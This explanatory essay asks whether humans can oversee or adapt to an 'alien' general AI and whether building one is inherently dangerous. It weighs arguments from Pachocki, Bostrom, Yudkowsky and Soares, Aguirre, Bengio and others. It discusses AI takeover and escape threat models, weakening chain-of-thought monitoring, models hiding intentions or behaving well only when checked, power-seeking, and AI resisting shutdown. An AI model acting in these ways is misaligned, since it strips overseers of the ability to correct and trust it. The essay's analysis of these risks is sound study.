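# Can Humans Adapt to or Oversee an Alien Intelligence, and Is General AI Inherently Dangerous?

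## What is being claimed, and what "alien" means

General AI means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, across fields. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly all of that work. Since at least 1863, writers have worried that people could neither supervise such machines nor live alongside them. The worry has become more practical now that companies build systems that write software and carry out research projects. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist warned of "an alien intellect exceeding our own" in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026).

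People who find the prospect alarming tend to treat three separate claims as one. The first is that humans cannot supervise an intelligence radically different from their own. The second is that humans cannot adjust to living with one. The third is that building one is inherently dangerous or horrifying, no matter who builds it or why. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false, but it is easy to mistake evidence for one for evidence for all three.

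If nobody can follow how an AI system makes its decisions about an electricity grid, oversight has failed, but people may still live with the system quite well if engineers have capped what it can switch off, kept a manual fallback and arranged compensation for customers who lose power. A system could also still be dangerous when its overseers understand everything it does and it obeys its owners perfectly. Pachocki worries about an extreme concentration of power once a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts. Good oversight by those few people would not prevent that, and might make it easier.

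Inherent danger is a separate question from oversight. Nitroglycerine is inherently dangerous, but chemists handle it under supervision. A system that no one can check might still be harmless, since being unable to read its goals is not evidence that they are bad. People can also feel horror without a threat of physical harm. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, objected on moral grounds to giving machines certain human roles, however well they might fill them.

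### Oversight, control, alignment, adaptation

Oversight means observing and judging what an AI system does, well enough to know when to step in. Control is the power to direct, limit, correct or stop the system whether or not it cooperates. Alignment is how well the system's own goals and conduct fit what humans want or value. Adaptation means changes in people, institutions and infrastructure that keep harm low and preserve real human influence at a given level of AI ability.

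A person can have control over a machine without having oversight of it. Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used an example from neurology to illustrate this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense where his limbs are. An operator who has a working off switch but doesn't know when to press it has the same problem. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

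Pachocki divides alignment into goal alignment, which is whether a system tries to accomplish the goal someone has set it, and value alignment, which is the ability to hold to general principles and act reasonably when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. He grants that the boundary is blurry, because taking a goal seriously means working out the intent behind it. The bottle factory, which did what its program required, shows why the distinction is still useful.

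### How a language model is made

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models, and much of the case for calling them alien rests on how companies make them. A model is a network of adjustable numbers, typically billions of them, that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). In the first stage, pretraining, a computer feeds the network passages from a vast collection of mostly human writing. It compares each prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the numbers to make that token more probable. Repeated an enormous number of times, these adjustments lower the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding text). The network picks up whatever helps it predict, including rules of grammar and facts of chemistry, without anyone writing them in.

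The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program, a person or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies have used it to produce reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, working notes mostly in ordinary language, before they answer or act. OpenAI tries to reward the outcome without judging the notes. The reason, according to Pachocki, is that if the notes are never judged in training, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in them, so people can monitor its reasoning by reading them. He reports, however, that this monitoring is becoming less effective.

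Companies try to make models behave well in two main ways, and Pachocki acknowledges that both have flaws. Developers can reward behaviour that agrees with a written specification, usually with an AI doing the grading. This works well in the average case but depends heavily on whether training covered the right situations. Developers can also steer the model towards a decent character it has already learned from human text. Intensive training on difficult objectives may then weaken that character, until the model adjusts its decent-seeming thoughts to suit the goal.

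This is the background to his remark that AI is "grown more than designed". Engineers chose the data and the optimisation step, but not the mechanisms that training produced. They study those mechanisms afterwards by methods he likens to neuroscience, and he describes the largest training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them. That description seems fair, but it isn't enough to show that AI is "alien". Children grow too, and these networks were trained largely on human writing, which is a reason to expect some resemblance to humans.

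### Four senses of "alien"

The word "alien" has no single meaning. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several properties that writers on AI have in mind when they use it, and these distinctions yield four senses.

Pachocki uses "alien" mostly to describe the systems' origin and abilities. They were produced by a process quite unlike biological development, and their skills can't be compared with human skills on a single scale. A model might, for example, be better than any person at breaking into computers but mediocre at other work. Such a system can be very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, as long as it surpasses them at enough things.

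Goals can be alien as well. Pierucci and colleagues describe two views of where a model's goals come from. In the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, people can analyse the Assistant's beliefs and aims in roughly human terms. On the "Shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the underlying network has its own agency and only play-acts the Assistant, and its real goals might be very strange. Which view is right matters a good deal for alignment. But an alien goal can still be easy to state, as the bottle factory's was.

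"Alien" can also describe ideas that people were unlikely to reach but can follow once they see them. Artiles and colleagues, whom Pierucci and colleagues cite for this sense, use "alien space of science" to mean coherent research directions that existing research communities would probably never propose. Wiener described a much older example, in which draughts-playing programs could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, with tactics he had not foreseen. Anyone who knew the rules could replay the game and see why the moves had worked.

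In the strongest sense of "alien", an intelligence uses concepts that humans cannot form. Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model makes internally and for which no adequate human concept exists. A (so far hypothetical) example would be a pattern of activity inside a model that researchers can locate, switch on and off, and tie to changes in behaviour, without ever being able to say what it represents. This is different from merely lacking a word. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue and English does not, but English speakers can learn the difference in a minute.

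Pierucci and colleagues use a formal counting argument to show that such concepts are possible. Every description a person can give is a finite string of symbols, and there are only countably many such strings. The possible properties of an infinite space of internal states correspond to its subsets, and by Cantor's theorem there are uncountably many of these, so some properties have no description. The argument is correct but shows rather little, because a real model runs on a digital computer with finitely many states, where every property has a finite description, though perhaps one far too long to read. The same argument would also apply to an idealised human brain. Pierucci and colleagues treat whether trained models use such concepts as an empirical question. If models do use them, the consequence for oversight is serious, because monitors look for categories that people have already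 defined, such as deception or power-seeking, and could miss a risk outside them.

Only alienness in this last sense would put a firm limit on what people can understand. Odd abilities make a system hard to measure, novel ideas make its work slow to check, and a bad goal is a problem even when everyone understands it.

### The idea before 2026

Earlier writers worried mostly about speed and power, and wrote less about incomprehensible concepts. In June 1863, Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius". Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, with usefulness to man in place of natural selection, and that people were therefore building their own successors. He predicted that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He thought people would probably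 be better off, since the machines would depend on them for repair and reproduction and so have reason to treat them kindly. He then called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was no longer possible, the servitude had already begun. His domesticated humans are comfortable but have no say, so they meet only half of the definition of adaptation given above.

Alan Turing expected something similar. In a 1951 BBC radio talk, he said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who quotes the talk in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, traces the danger to giving machines fixed objectives. He proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so have reason to defer to them. If he is right, the danger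 comes from one kind of design, and a different design could avoid it.

Wiener added that although people might eventually understand any machine they make, they might do so only years or generations after it had acted. He also saw a contradiction in wanting a servant who is both clever and obedient: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He expected bad results whenever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" worked towards a common purpose without fully communicating what it was. That remark comes closest to the modern talk of alien minds, and it implies that the remedy is better communication.

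The idea of an "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, setting off the explosion. It would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) but saw no hope of meeting that condition. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, he argued, they would surely find some helpful advice to give their masters that happened to set them free.

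The prisoner in that story is an ordinary human mind, alien only in its speed, so the argument, if it works, also applies to familiar minds. Vinge did think that a "strong" superhumanity would differ from people in kind (a dog's mind might never arrive at a human insight, however fast it ran), but he admitted that it was hard to say what the difference would be. He was also sure that competition would defeat any attempt to forbid the technology.

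### Pachocki's essay

By the autumn of 2026, these questions applied to existing products. Pachocki describes reasoning models that operate computers, collaborate with people and with each other, carry out research projects, and are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as its most capable model, with advances in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) notes that three days later, on the date of the essay, the company reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. These are a developer's statements about its own systems, and a count of workdays doesn't measure the quality of the work. Pachocki observes that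 current methods improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones, so published achievements may well overstate the models' abilities.

He argues that more computing power keeps producing more capable systems, and he strongly expects this to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. Because the process that makes these systems is so unlike the one that makes people, he says, nobody can assume that they hold human principles or that they extend those principles to new cases as a person would. He calls this extension generalisation and considers it the fundamental difficulty, because more capable systems will meet situations further and further from their training and must behave well there even when they believe no one is watching. He sees no satisfactory theory to predict whether they will, so developers have to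 observe how they behave, which makes monitoring arguably more important than the alignment techniques themselves. He adds that the main monitoring method is weakening.

Pachocki thinks the best objection to slowing down is the need for defence. Other people's AI will attack computer networks and may help to create pathogens, so defenders will need powerful, aligned systems of their own. He accepts this and intends OpenAI to build them, but he doesn't accept it as an excuse for racing at all costs.

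The essay bases its forecast of self-improvement on "internal results" that it does not set out, so readers have to take the forecast largely on trust. The case for caution depends less on that forecast, because the weaknesses the essay describes in alignment and monitoring already affect existing models.

Pachocki calls the problems with monitoring "not necessarily insurmountable", reports that Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and looks forward to friendly and honest AI. Mint reads him as saying that progress could outrun society's ability to manage the consequences, not that capable AI is inherently harmful, and this reading seems right. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also headed *An Alien Mind*, praised the warning but pointed out that the plan ultimately relies on automated researchers to solve alignment, and that OpenAI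 is not trying to steer away from self-improvement. Pachocki does say that he wants to steer research towards alignment and to slow down where confidence is lacking. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards, and wants those standards to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them.

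## Arguments that general AI is dangerous by its nature

People who call general AI "inherently" dangerous can mean at least three things. They may mean that it would be dangerous whatever its design. They may mean that it is dangerous by default, so that it will do great harm unless somebody does something specific, and probably difficult, to prevent it. Or they may mean only that the chance of disaster is too high to accept, given the people and companies likely to build it.

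A simple formula shows how far apart these claims are. If successful prevention means that no disaster happens, then

P(disaster) = P(prevention fails) × P(disaster | prevention fails).

The risk of extinction from general AI is the chance that prevention fails multiplied by the chance that a failure kills everybody. If every possible system is dangerous, no precaution works and the first chance is 1. Someone who thinks general AI is dangerous by default believes the second chance is high, but may be quite hopeful that prevention will succeed. The claim that the risk is unacceptable concerns only the product, which can be too large even when both chances are small. For example, if prevention fails one time in five and one failure in twenty kills everybody, the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, or eighty million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Whether anyone may run such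 a risk depends on the benefits and, as a separate moral question, on whether the people exposed to it have agreed.

A single safe design, even one never built, would refute the claim that every possible general AI is dangerous. The claim is therefore hard to defend without a proof that control is impossible. Most people who warn about general AI don't rely on such a proof, although their wording sometimes suggests that they do.

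### A second species

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives what he considers the most succinct argument for AI risk in the opening essay of his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. It has one premise:

1. General AI systems would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans.
2. Therefore, that's scary.

He describes this as "very far from airtight logic" and uses it to prompt an intuition when he has only two sentences to explain the subject. If there is time for a third, he might add that humans won't be able to stop superintelligent AIs whose goals end up in conflict with their own. This addition explains why the imbalance of power in the premise matters, since what happens to humans will depend on the AIs' goals.

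Stuart Russell makes a similar comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019), which he calls the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas also accidentally gave rise to humans, and gorillas now have little future beyond what humans allow them. Few people wish gorillas harm, but people wanted the forest for other things. The comparison illustrates dependence better than extermination, since gorillas still exist, partly because some humans decided to protect them.

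Unlike gorillas, which had no say in how humans turned out, people can shape the AI they build. Carlsmith makes the same point about the comparison with arriving aliens, writing that "we get to build the aliens in question". Developers choose the training data, the objectives and the tools a system can use, and they can test it before release. How reassuring this is depends on how well they can use those choices, and Pachocki says both of the main methods for making models behave well have flaws.

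Humans also face a problem that gorillas never had, because the AI systems they build may seem misleadingly human. Carlsmith recalls Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska, refused to carry bear spray or fence his camp, and often spoke of his love for the bears. One of them killed and ate him and his girlfriend in 2003. A man who helped clean up the site thought Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects the reverse problem with AI systems, because developers train them to seem human and they may have reasons to seem more human than they are. A friendly manner would then be weak evidence of what a system is really like. He doesn't conclude that fear is the only proper response, and he wishes there were more room for curiosity and respect towards what may be fellow creatures.

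Another reply is that powerful species often leave weaker ones alone, or even look after them. People keep bees for their usefulness, avoid jellyfish and mostly ignore plankton. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with one, so ability alone doesn't determine which will happen. This reply counters the claim that a stronger species must be hostile. It is less reassuring about AI, because most of those peaceful pairs of species need different things. Humans displaced animals and plants that lived where they wanted to farm, and those cases are more worrying.

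Even if AI systems gain power, humans do not necessarily lose it. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer obtain food and shelter, form relationships or otherwise build a good life. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. None of these follows simply because another party is stronger. A basketball coach has power over the players, but they have agreed to it and it serves their interests, so it would be odd to call them disempowered.

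Bales concludes that AI power could disempower humans in several ways, but that the most radical forms would require extremely powerful AI systems, and he considers the case for expecting such systems speculative. Domination would require less power, since on one philosophical view a master who never gives a slave an order still dominates him by being able to give one. Bales thinks this sort of domination would plausibly exist if AI systems were capable and numerous, ran crucial parts of the economy and the armed forces, and had no concern for human flourishing. In this case, the second-species argument does identify a danger that doesn't depend on AI systems behaving badly. But the danger would come from their unaccountable power, which people may be able to withhold even from a very intelligent machine.

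### Goals that training did not intend

Carlsmith's premise leaves open what the second species would want. Two ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) are meant to answer that question. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means. Combined with a claim about training, they give a longer argument:

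1. Some advanced AI systems will be goal-driven, choosing actions because those actions promote some goal.
2. High intelligence doesn't guarantee a good goal (orthogonality).
3. Developers don't know how to make training produce the goals they intend.
4. Money, resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so goal-driven systems will tend to seek them (instrumental convergence).
5. Sufficiently capable systems that seek power will get it.
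6. Therefore, unless somebody prevents it, AI systems will take power from humans and use it for ends that leave humans out.

Bales explains why people believe the individual steps. Developers may deliberately build goal-driven systems because it is useful to give a machine a goal, or systems may become goal-driven through training. More money usually lets an agent achieve more of its goal, so a system might not stop acquiring money once it had a comfortable amount. People might already have given AI systems a great deal of power by the time one tried to seize more.

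Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most alarming version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It rests mainly on a claim about training, which they compare with natural selection. Selection rewarded human ancestors for passing on their genes, but humans came to like sweet food and sex rather than to care about passing on their genes above all else, and they went on to invent calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. In the same way, they argue, training rewards useful behaviour but gives the model drives that only happened to accompany that behaviour during training. Once the model has options that training never covered, those drives could lead it to do things nobody wanted. They expect a superintelligence with such drives to kill everyone, because it would have uses for the planet's matter and energy and no particular reason to keep people alive.

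Their conclusion applies only if somebody builds the superintelligence with something like present techniques and understanding. So even this is a claim about what happens by default, though they make it very confidently. It doesn't rule out a safe superintelligence built by people who know much more.

The comparison with natural selection partly supports their claim about training. Natural selection is an optimising process that shaped minds without giving them its own objective. But it works without foresight or any inspection of the result, whereas developers can look at a model's behaviour, change the training and try again. Developers also start from human writing, although how human-like that makes a model has to be measured. However, repeated correction can teach a system to look right in exactly the situations that developers check.

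*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, illustrates the last point with human psychopaths, some of whom know how people expect them to behave and can do it when it suits them. Feedback can teach a system what to say, Aguirre argues, but nobody has even a theoretical method for making it care. He also compares instrumental goals in AI to corporate behavior. A company that pursues only profit may end up acquiring political influence, becoming secretive or undermining inconvenient science, and an AI with the harmless-sounding goal of making money or reducing pollution could do the same, but faster. The comparison is fair, but laws, competitors and employees often stop companies from doing these things, so the argument also depends on the premise that an AI system would escape similar restraints.

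#### What instrumental convergence establishes

Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible. It implies that a very intelligent machine need not be wise or kind, but it gives no probability to any particular goal. Bales lists several ways in which the later steps of the argument could fail. Even with imperfect control over a system's goals, developers might still give it a minimal respect for humans. Training might produce something like moral prohibitions, which rule out harmful means whatever the end. A system able to seize power might also be able to reflect on its reasons and come to care about people. Language models might make it easier to give a system a decent goal. Bales doesn't claim that any of these will happen. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts parts of the argument and partly because he expects people to act on the risk.

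Bales also follows other writers in using "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Under that definition, the claim that power is useful for most goals is close to a tautology. The argument works only if a particular system, in its particular circumstances, would best achieve its own goal by seeking power at human expense.

A simple calculation makes it plausible that a machine would resist shutdown, but it proves little. Suppose the machine can accept shutdown, which leads to one fixed outcome, or resist, which keeps *n* other outcomes open. If its goal ranks the *n* + 1 outcomes at random, with every ranking equally likely, each outcome has the same chance of being its favourite, so the chance that it prefers to resist is *n*/(*n* + 1). With nine other outcomes, that is 90 per cent. But the result depends on how one counts outcomes, and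 it assumes that goals are random and that resisting has no drawbacks and always works. Developers can try to train a system to rank "shut down when asked" first, and if they succeed, the calculation no longer applies.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the question. He found that even an agent with randomly chosen desires will tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He did not find a similar tendency towards the other means that Bostrom had listed, such as acquiring resources. Gallow concluded that these tendencies at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence is likely to end in catastrophe. This seems right if instrumental convergence is considered alone. Gallow's result is less of a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares than for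 Bostrom, because their case doesn't require goals to be random. They think that training will produce specific bad goals, which is a claim about machine learning that decision theory can't settle.

#### Whether capability would run away

AI systems that seek power can get it more easily if they improve so fast that nobody has time to respond, as Good imagined in 1965. David Thorstad challenges the idea of such rapid improvement in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field matures, that progress in one component can be held up by another, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take, and that physical resources eventually run short.

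The disagreement is partly about how the gain from each round of self-improvement compares with the gain from the round before. If each gain is *r* times the previous one, and *r* is less than 1, the gains add up to a finite total of 1/(1 − *r*) times the first gain. At *r* = 0.5, endless self-improvement achieves only twice what the first round did. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Thorstad gives reasons to expect *r* to fall, but they don't establish how soon. At *r* = 0.99, the total is a hundred times the first gain, which could be enough to overwhelm human institutions.

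Bales also mentions diminishing returns, but describes two feedback loops that don't require an intelligence explosion. AI tools help engineers make better AI tools, and profits pay for research that brings more profits. Slower growth gives people time to notice and correct failures, but it doesn't make the eventual systems less capable. Thorstad's argument therefore mostly concerns the chance that prevention fails, not what would happen if it did.

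### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, the essay that contains the chapter on the current path, places the danger in a combination of properties. By autonomy he means independence of action, by generality a broad and adaptable scope, and by intelligence competence at cognitive tasks. In early 2025 he wrote that AI systems could be highly capable but narrow, general but in need of constant human oversight, or autonomous within a limited field. His argument runs roughly as follows:

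1. Full general AI would combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans.
2. A superhuman system of this kind would have goals, agency and abilities beyond those of humans, who could neither understand nor predict it.
3. Nobody can control something that they can neither understand nor predict.
4. Therefore, such a system would be "inherently uncontrollable".

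This argument is more specific than the comparison with a second species. As a remedy, Aguirre proposes building "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it does not combine all three properties at a high level. He wants governments to cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, and to hold developers who combine the three properties strictly liable for harm. If he is right that such tools would be governable, neither intelligence nor generality is dangerous enough on its own to justify a ban.

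Unpredictability alone doesn't seem to make an AI uncontrollable. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but can predict losing and can stop playing. Engineers can restrict a machine's access to money, networks and tools without knowing what it would do with them. Those restrictions might fail if the system is better than its guards at breaking into computers. Control therefore depends on what the system can do relative to the safeguards around it, as well as on whether anyone understands it.

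Aguirre's chapter on the current path claims only that general AI is dangerous by default, which is weaker than "inherently" suggests. He grants that somebody could conceivably make a general AI completely obedient, but says that nobody knows how. He also uses a puzzling example of lost control, in which ChatGPT refuses to help a user mix a poison and would refuse an OpenAI employee too. The refusal does show that a machine can't both obey every command and hold firm to a principle. But OpenAI trained it to refuse, as he acknowledges, so the example shows a company limiting its users' control more than losing its own.

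Aguirre then argues that even a perfectly obedient general AI would be dangerous. Rival states would see that whoever obtained it first might gain power over everybody else. He thinks such a race can end in only four ways: somebody stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He considers a peaceful stop difficult because each side fears that the other would carry on. He expects the other three endings to lead to catastrophic war or to humans losing control to the machines.

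Competition could also lead people to give up control voluntarily. A chief executive whose rivals use AI advisers has to use them too, and the advice is good "over and over again". Eventually the executive approves what the company does while understanding little of it. This danger comes from many sensible decisions to delegate and can arise even if the AI is obedient, so it is harder to fix with better alignment.

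These worries are serious, but they concern a world with a few companies racing each other, weak regulation and hostile great powers. Aguirre acknowledges that much depends on the context of development. His argument about war therefore supports the claim that the chance of disaster is unacceptable at present, but it is weaker evidence that general AI is dangerous by its nature.

#### AI as a normal technology

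In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the view of AI behind this argument. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, which doesn't mean trivial. They argue that AI is a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and that its economic and social effects will probably unfold over decades, because developers have to turn new methods into products and organisations have to learn to use them. Organisations adopt them especially slowly where mistakes could have serious consequences.

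They also separate intelligence from power. In their view, what matters is a system's power to affect its environment, which humans can limit in many ways without perfect alignment, including audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and fail-safes like those engineers use elsewhere. A company that hands important decisions to an unreliable system will also suffer the consequences, so competition doesn't always push towards more delegation. They recommend policies that make society resilient to many kinds of failure, and they oppose drastic restrictions aimed at superintelligence.

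This is a good answer to anyone who thinks loss of control comes with intelligence. It is less convincing in the situation that worries Aguirre, where the AI gives excellent results for years and people stop checking. The slow timetable is also the part of their view that events could most easily disprove. The agents that Pachocki describes already carry out research projects, at least inside the company that makes them, and software can spread faster than power stations did. But quick adoption in software firms would not show that hospitals or armies will adopt AI as quickly.

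#### An AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a different solution in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. One part would form theories to explain the data it receives, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both parts would explicitly track their uncertainty. Such a system could be very intelligent and answer questions about any subject, but it would lack autonomy.

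If this design is feasible, a highly intelligent and general AI does not have to be dangerous, and much of the danger would come from autonomy. That would fit the argument about instrumental goals, which assumes that the system pursues a goal. However, a user can turn answers into actions. Someone could repeatedly ask the system which step would best advance a plan, carry out that step automatically and report the result. The loop as a whole would behave like an agent, even if no part of it had a goal.

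Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. This might work well if the estimates remain accurate for actions planned by a very capable agent. The proposal also has to compete commercially with autonomous systems, which many customers want because they do the work rather than just give advice. A non-agentic design is still possible, but somebody would have to keep it non-agentic after release.

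### Systems without a defined scope

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres reach the word "unsafe" by a different route in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Most of that paper criticises the ideologies that they see behind the pursuit of general AI, and they have little sympathy with the people who forecast a machine takeover. Their engineering argument can stand apart from the rest:

1. Engineers make a system safe by defining what it is for and the conditions in which it should work, and then testing it against that definition.
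2. A general AI is supposed to do any task in any environment, so it has no such definition.
3. Without a definition, nobody can say which tests would be enough.
4. Therefore, nobody can establish that a general AI is safe, and trying to build one is an unsafe practice.

The argument applies even to a mediocre system, as long as its makers offer it for everything, so it has some force against products that people already use. It does not depend on the system having goals, consciousness or superhuman ability. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on well-defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures.

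Elementary statistics supports the point about tests. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. (If the rate were *p*, the chance of no failures would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is close to 3/*n*.) So three thousand clean trials support a failure rate below one in a thousand, but only if the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use. Engineers can roughly describe those situations for a lift or a tumour detector, but not for a system that does anything anyone asks of it, so three thousand clean trials may be little evidence of how such a system will handle the next new use. Pachocki, who works at a company that builds such systems, raises much the same problem in his worry about generalisation.

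A possible reply is that people are general too. Nobody can test a doctor in every situation a doctor might face, so society licenses doctors for a defined role, supervises them and holds them responsible for mistakes. A hospital could similarly test a general model on one kind of scan and give it access to nothing else. The deployment would then have a defined scope even though the model doesn't. But examiners know from long experience that somebody who passes a medical exam probably won't fail bizarrely in routine work. People have much less experience with what an AI model's test results predict. The reply also doesn't address products sold as general-purpose assistants, or agents that can use a computer freely.

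Of the four arguments, this one depends least on the current state of technology or politics, because the missing definition follows from generality itself. Its conclusion is also the most modest, since being unable to show that a system is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous. A system could pass every test anyone thought of, remain uncertified and never hurt anybody. The argument does justify distrusting any precise, low estimate of risk, which makes the risk unacceptable to anyone who requires such an estimate before going ahead.

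### How often people use these arguments

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used the Lex Fridman Podcast to study which of these arguments divide people. The podcast is a series of long interviews whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. A September 2026 revision of the paper covers almost all of the first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

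Language models did most of the reading, first summarising what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. They then broke each summary into chains of reasoning, each with a conclusion and its premises. They labelled every premise as a present or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgement or a definition. They also added premises that a speaker had left unstated but that the argument needed. Two models worked independently at each stage, and a third compared their results and made the final decision.

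Truong and colleagues obtained 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, of which 209 concerned threats to human existence. They paired optimistic chains of reasoning about these threats with pessimistic chains by other speakers. Of the 9,182 pairs, 7,526 contained a real disagreement. They then used the models to look for the root of each disagreement, meaning a difference that would remove the later ones if the speakers resolved it. Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1 per cent of the roots but only 28.6 per cent of the premises. Forecasts made up 25.7 per cent of the roots and 10.7 per cent of the premises. Value judgements were less common among the roots (11.1 per cent) than among the premises (16.6 per cent).

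The models also grouped chains that relied on the same causal story. These are some of the groups in the debate about human existence:

| Causal story | Side | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
| Technology outpaces human control | Pessimistic | 11 | 10 |
| No credible near-term path to superintelligence | Optimistic | 10 | 10 |
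| The risk is human misuse, not autonomous AI | Optimistic | 8 | 8 |
| An intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable | Pessimistic | 6 | 4 |
| AI without evolved drives has no motive to threaten people | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| Alien AI minds evade human understanding | Pessimistic | 5 | 4 |

The claim that an intelligence gap by itself makes AI uncontrollable appears in only six chains, from four speakers, and the claim about alien minds is about as rare. The most common pessimistic argument among these guests depends on misaligned goals as well as a difference in ability, as Yudkowsky and Soares's does.

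These counts have limits. The guests Fridman invited don't represent AI researchers or the public. The groups overlap, because a speaker who fears a misaligned superintelligence probably also assumes that people couldn't control it, even if the models put that chain in another group. The labels also depend on the method. In the earlier version of the study, definitions made up 17 per cent of the roots in this debate, far above their share of the premises, but the revision put them at 4 per cent, slightly below that share. The finding about causes and forecasts held in both versions. The models inferred 42.5 per cent of the value premises from what speakers left unsaid, so the apparent agreement on values depends partly on those inferences.

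Counting speakers can't show whether an argument is sound. Four people may be right when twelve disagree with them, and guests on the same podcast have often read the same books, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Counting is useful for finding which parts of an argument would have to change for people to change their minds.

Yann LeCun thinks that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks of AI, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence is effectively impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one, and whether the historical record of countermeasures applies to a disaster that leaves no second chance. LeCun's position depends on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them,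 so a single mistake that they did not survive would be enough for Yampolskiy's argument.

Evidence can probably help settle whether the risk is inherent in advanced AI or comes from human misuse, although the earlier version of the study treats this as a clash of basic world views that evidence can do little to resolve. Researchers can test what goals a training method produces and whether safeguards hold against more capable systems, and they can observe whether people keep checking a machine that is nearly always right. Such results can't prove that every future system will be safe or dangerous, but they can change estimates of how likely prevention is to fail.

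## Arguments that building it is horrifying in itself

Some objections to general AI would remain even if the chance of disaster were tiny. A person can think it wrong to give certain work to a machine, even one that does it well, or wrong for humans to arrange their own replacement, even by something kind. But it is often hard to tell whether people who raise such objections are giving a reason or describing how the prospect makes them feel.

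### Weizenbaum on work that belongs to people

Joseph Weizenbaum made the classic case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) describes the book as being about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. Weizenbaum did not deny that machines could be intelligent, but he thought any such intelligence would be alien to human concerns, and that some tasks should therefore stay with people.

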